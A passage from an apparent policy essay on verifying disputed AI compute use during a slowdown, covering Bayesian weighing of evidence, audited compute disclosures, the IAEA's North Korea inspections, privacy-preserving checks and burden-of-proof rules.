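| The detailed monitoring archive for those weeks is missing | operator | 1.5 |

The four ratios multiply to 90, so the final odds are 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1. That is a probability of about 82%.

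This calculation treats the four findings as independent, which they probably aren't. The operator's three records may come from one administrator, who could have copied the same wrong date or label into all of them. A permitted scientific simulation would also have produced the chain of jobs and the heavy traffic. Once the inspector has seen the jobs, the traffic is weaker evidence of a large run, and its ratio has to reflect that.

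Suppose that, among sites whose scheduler shows such a chain of jobs, 96% of those with a hidden run and 80% of those without one also show heavy network traffic. The traffic then has a ratio of 1.2 instead of 4, which lowers the combined ratio from 90 to 27 and the probability to 57%. If the inspector treats the administrator's three records as a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 5, the combined ratio is 15 and the probability is 43%.

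An independent record can more than make up for the loss. Suppose a server manufacturer has records of hundreds of returned parts and fault reports that match the failed jobs, and the inspector assigns this evidence a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds rise from 0.75:1 to 7.5:1, or a probability of 88%, which is a larger increase than the two extra records from the same administrator provide.

The inspector also has to multiply in the likelihood ratios for evidence that favors the operator. An inspector who searches 40 records but uses only the ratios from the four suspicious ones would conclude that almost any site had hosted a large run. If a former engineer with no reason to lie confirms that the site ran an inference service, the ratio for that testimony might be 0.4, which would reduce the original probability of 82% to 64%.

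The prior odds matter as much as the evidence, and governments are most likely to dispute them. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the same four independent findings give a 47% probability that a large run took place, while odds of 1 to 5 give 95%. An inspector should therefore publish the likelihood ratios separately, so that each government can apply them to its own prior odds.

### Audited disclosures of compute use

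The inspector's work would be much easier if the operator had put an account of its chip-hours on record before the dispute. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, except switching the chips off, needs such a system. Without it, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

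Dean and Larsen worked out the details a week later. Every workload gets a database entry with its GPU-hours, type of chip and owner or user. An entry for a research workload also lists the code, the datasets and any other jobs the workload started. An entry for inference lists the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training and, unless the customer has forbidden storage, a transcript.

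The company then converts the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit and sorts them into categories. In the example disclosure, 64% goes to research that makes the models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to misuse monitors, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle time. The remaining 2% goes to serving customers whose data the company later trains on. Each disclosure might cover two weeks and would include an estimate of its error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

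Lifland would have the auditor confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. For inference, *How to pace the US frontier* suggests giving auditors as much access as privileged employees, so that they can check that work labeled as serving customers really is. The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a disguised project used 10% of the compute in that pool, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including it. A training run labeled as customer inference would not be in the pool, so the auditor would have to catch it another way.

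Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. At the example site, 6% of the chip-hours is 4.2 million, far less than the run needs, so the method could detect the run there. But if the figure applies to a company's total, 6% of a million H100s over 58.5 days is 84 million chip-hours, and the method could miss the entire example run.

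Dean and Larsen also acknowledge that executives might lie, employees might run a project without the leadership's knowledge, and companies might technically comply with the categories while outsourcing the work or labeling capabilities research as something else. To discourage false reports, they would put the disclosures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland rates confidence in the general argument as medium.

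The dates of the operator's disclosures may be the most valuable part for an inspector who arrives late. At least four two-week disclosures would overlap with the example run. If the operator had told its auditor in April that 60% of the chips were idle, it couldn't say in July that those chips had been generating synthetic data at the time without contradicting itself.

### How inspectors disproved a declared history in North Korea

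The IAEA's work in North Korea shows how an inspector can disprove an account of past activity without having witnessed the activity. In its initial report on its nuclear material, submitted on May 4, 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign, in 1990. Its foreign minister had promised a visiting Carnegie delegation that the IAEA "will be able to see anything it likes" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

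Inspections began the same month. According to an IAEA report, inspectors took samples at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant for reprocessing used fuel. They sampled the plutonium that North Korea presented and the liquid waste that it said the same campaign had produced.

Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and separates it into plutonium and waste. The mix of isotopes in both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should indicate the same length of time. The IAEA found that North Korea's plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says the results suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared.

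The inspectors then took more samples, asked for the plant's operating records and requested visits to two other sites. American satellite images showed structures there of a type that usually stores nuclear waste, and somebody had planted trees to disguise them. Sampling more waste would have helped the inspectors calculate how much plutonium North Korea had actually separated. According to an IAEA account, a mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 explained that the agency couldn't verify the declaration without this access.

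North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military. On February 9, the IAEA's head formally requested access under the agreement's articles on special inspections. A United Nations document records that North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but not to open the sites. In a paper for a 1995 conference (United Nations, 1995), it argued that the agreement didn't oblige it to open military sites and that doing so would amount to disarming itself. Inspectors had already visited one of the two sites but wanted to return to drill and take samples.

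The samples showed that the declared history was wrong, but not what had actually happened. The IAEA reported that it still couldn't verify the 1992 declaration in both 2002 and 2022 (IAEA, 2002; IAEA, 2022).

An AI inspector could use the same reasoning. A declared history of inference implies a certain amount of tokens, energy and outgoing traffic, and a set of customers. If generating the tokens would have required twice as many chips as the site had, or the carrier counted a tenth of the expected traffic, the declaration is false, whatever the chips were doing. The nuclear inspectors had an advantage, though, because North Korea couldn't alter isotopes the way an operator can edit its logs.

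### Protecting trade secrets

An operator can reasonably refuse to show an inspector its model, its training methods or its customers' messages, and much of the investigation doesn't need them. For the timeline and the compute balance, the operator can replace the names of users and projects in the scheduler's table with codes, as long as the same code always stands for the same account. The utility's readings and the chip count contain no algorithms.

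The inspector can also turn a question into a claim that is either true or false, such as "no job used more than 5,000 chips for over a week between March and May". A computer that both sides trust could check the claim against the full records and reveal only whether it is true. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn policy goals into concrete claims that another country can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

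Baker and colleagues propose disclosing more information as suspicion grows. A routine test would output a single bit, compliant or not. A few kilobytes would help an investigator more but could reveal an algorithm or some of the users' data. If doubt remained, the two sides could allow more people to read the operator's declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees and, in a serious case, ending with the inspector reading the code.

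Protecting customers' privacy conflicts most directly with late inspections. Companies sometimes promise to store no customer data, and Baker and colleagues mention keeping it for perhaps a few days as one way to limit leaks. Once the data is deleted, nobody could re-run old requests to confirm the declared inference. Baker and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as letting large customers keep their own logs and exempting small ones.

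Another suggestion is for the operator to keep only a random sample of its data. The operator would send the inspector hashes of all the data, and the inspector would choose which items the operator must keep, without seeing their contents. If a fifth of the declared inference were fake, 30 randomly chosen items would all be genuine only 0.1% of the time. The operator could delete everything else, and the inspector could still test the declaration months later.

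### Grounds for a further inspection and proof of a violation

An inspector can justify another inspection with much weaker evidence than an accusation requires. If wrongly accusing an operator is nine times as bad as missing a violation, the inspector should be at least 90% sure before making an accusation. If an unnecessary inspection is only a twentieth as bad as a missed violation, a probability of about 5% is enough to inspect again. The 43% from the cautious calculation would justify more access but not an accusation. Even 82% would be too low for an accusation, because 18 of every 100 sites accused at that probability would be innocent.

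Baker and colleagues describe steps between these extremes. The inspector could ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If that didn't help, the inspector could open a focused investigation, with more random samples and more interviews at the suspect site. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping the example hall would cost the operator about $2.4 million a day.

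MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes letting the United States and China each demand an inspection of a particular site on suspicion. If an operator has split a run among many sites, evidence at one might lead inspectors to the others, even if the operator encrypted its connections and generated misleading traffic. An agreement that required proof before an inspection would make this kind of discovery impossible.

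Both sides need to know in advance what each finding will lead to. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs. It recommends testing a verification system to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of investigations that always ends by attributing the finding to either technical error or malice. If the run ended months ago, investigators may be unable to decide between the two because the records they need may no longer exist.

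An operator that can't account for its compute should arguably bear the burden of proof, because it ran the machines and is the only party that could have kept a full record. If an inspector always had to prove what the missing chip-hours were used for, an operator's best defense would be to delete its records. Baker and colleagues observe in a note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does, and could also define refusal as a procedural violation in itself.

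An operator may be willing to cooperate but unable to produce the evidence. Even the cooperative Göttingen center lacked usable archives for most of its GPU failures. An operator whose servers are inefficient could fail the compute balance, and one that promised its customers privacy may have had to delete the data that would prove its innocence. A rule that presumed guilt would also give a hostile government an easy way to harass a rival's companies.

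A fairer rule would make the burden of proof depend on what the operator had agreed to record. The agreement could list the records, set a retention period and fix an allowance for unexplained chip-hours. The inspector would first have to show a gap larger than the allowance, with the error range read in the operator's favor. In the example, that means using 35 million chip-hours rather than 51 million. The operator would then have to explain the gap. If it couldn't, it would face closer inspection and a penalty for poor records, but not a finding that it had trained a forbidden model. The burden would have to stay with the inspector for any months before the agreement took effect, because the operator had no duty to keep records then.
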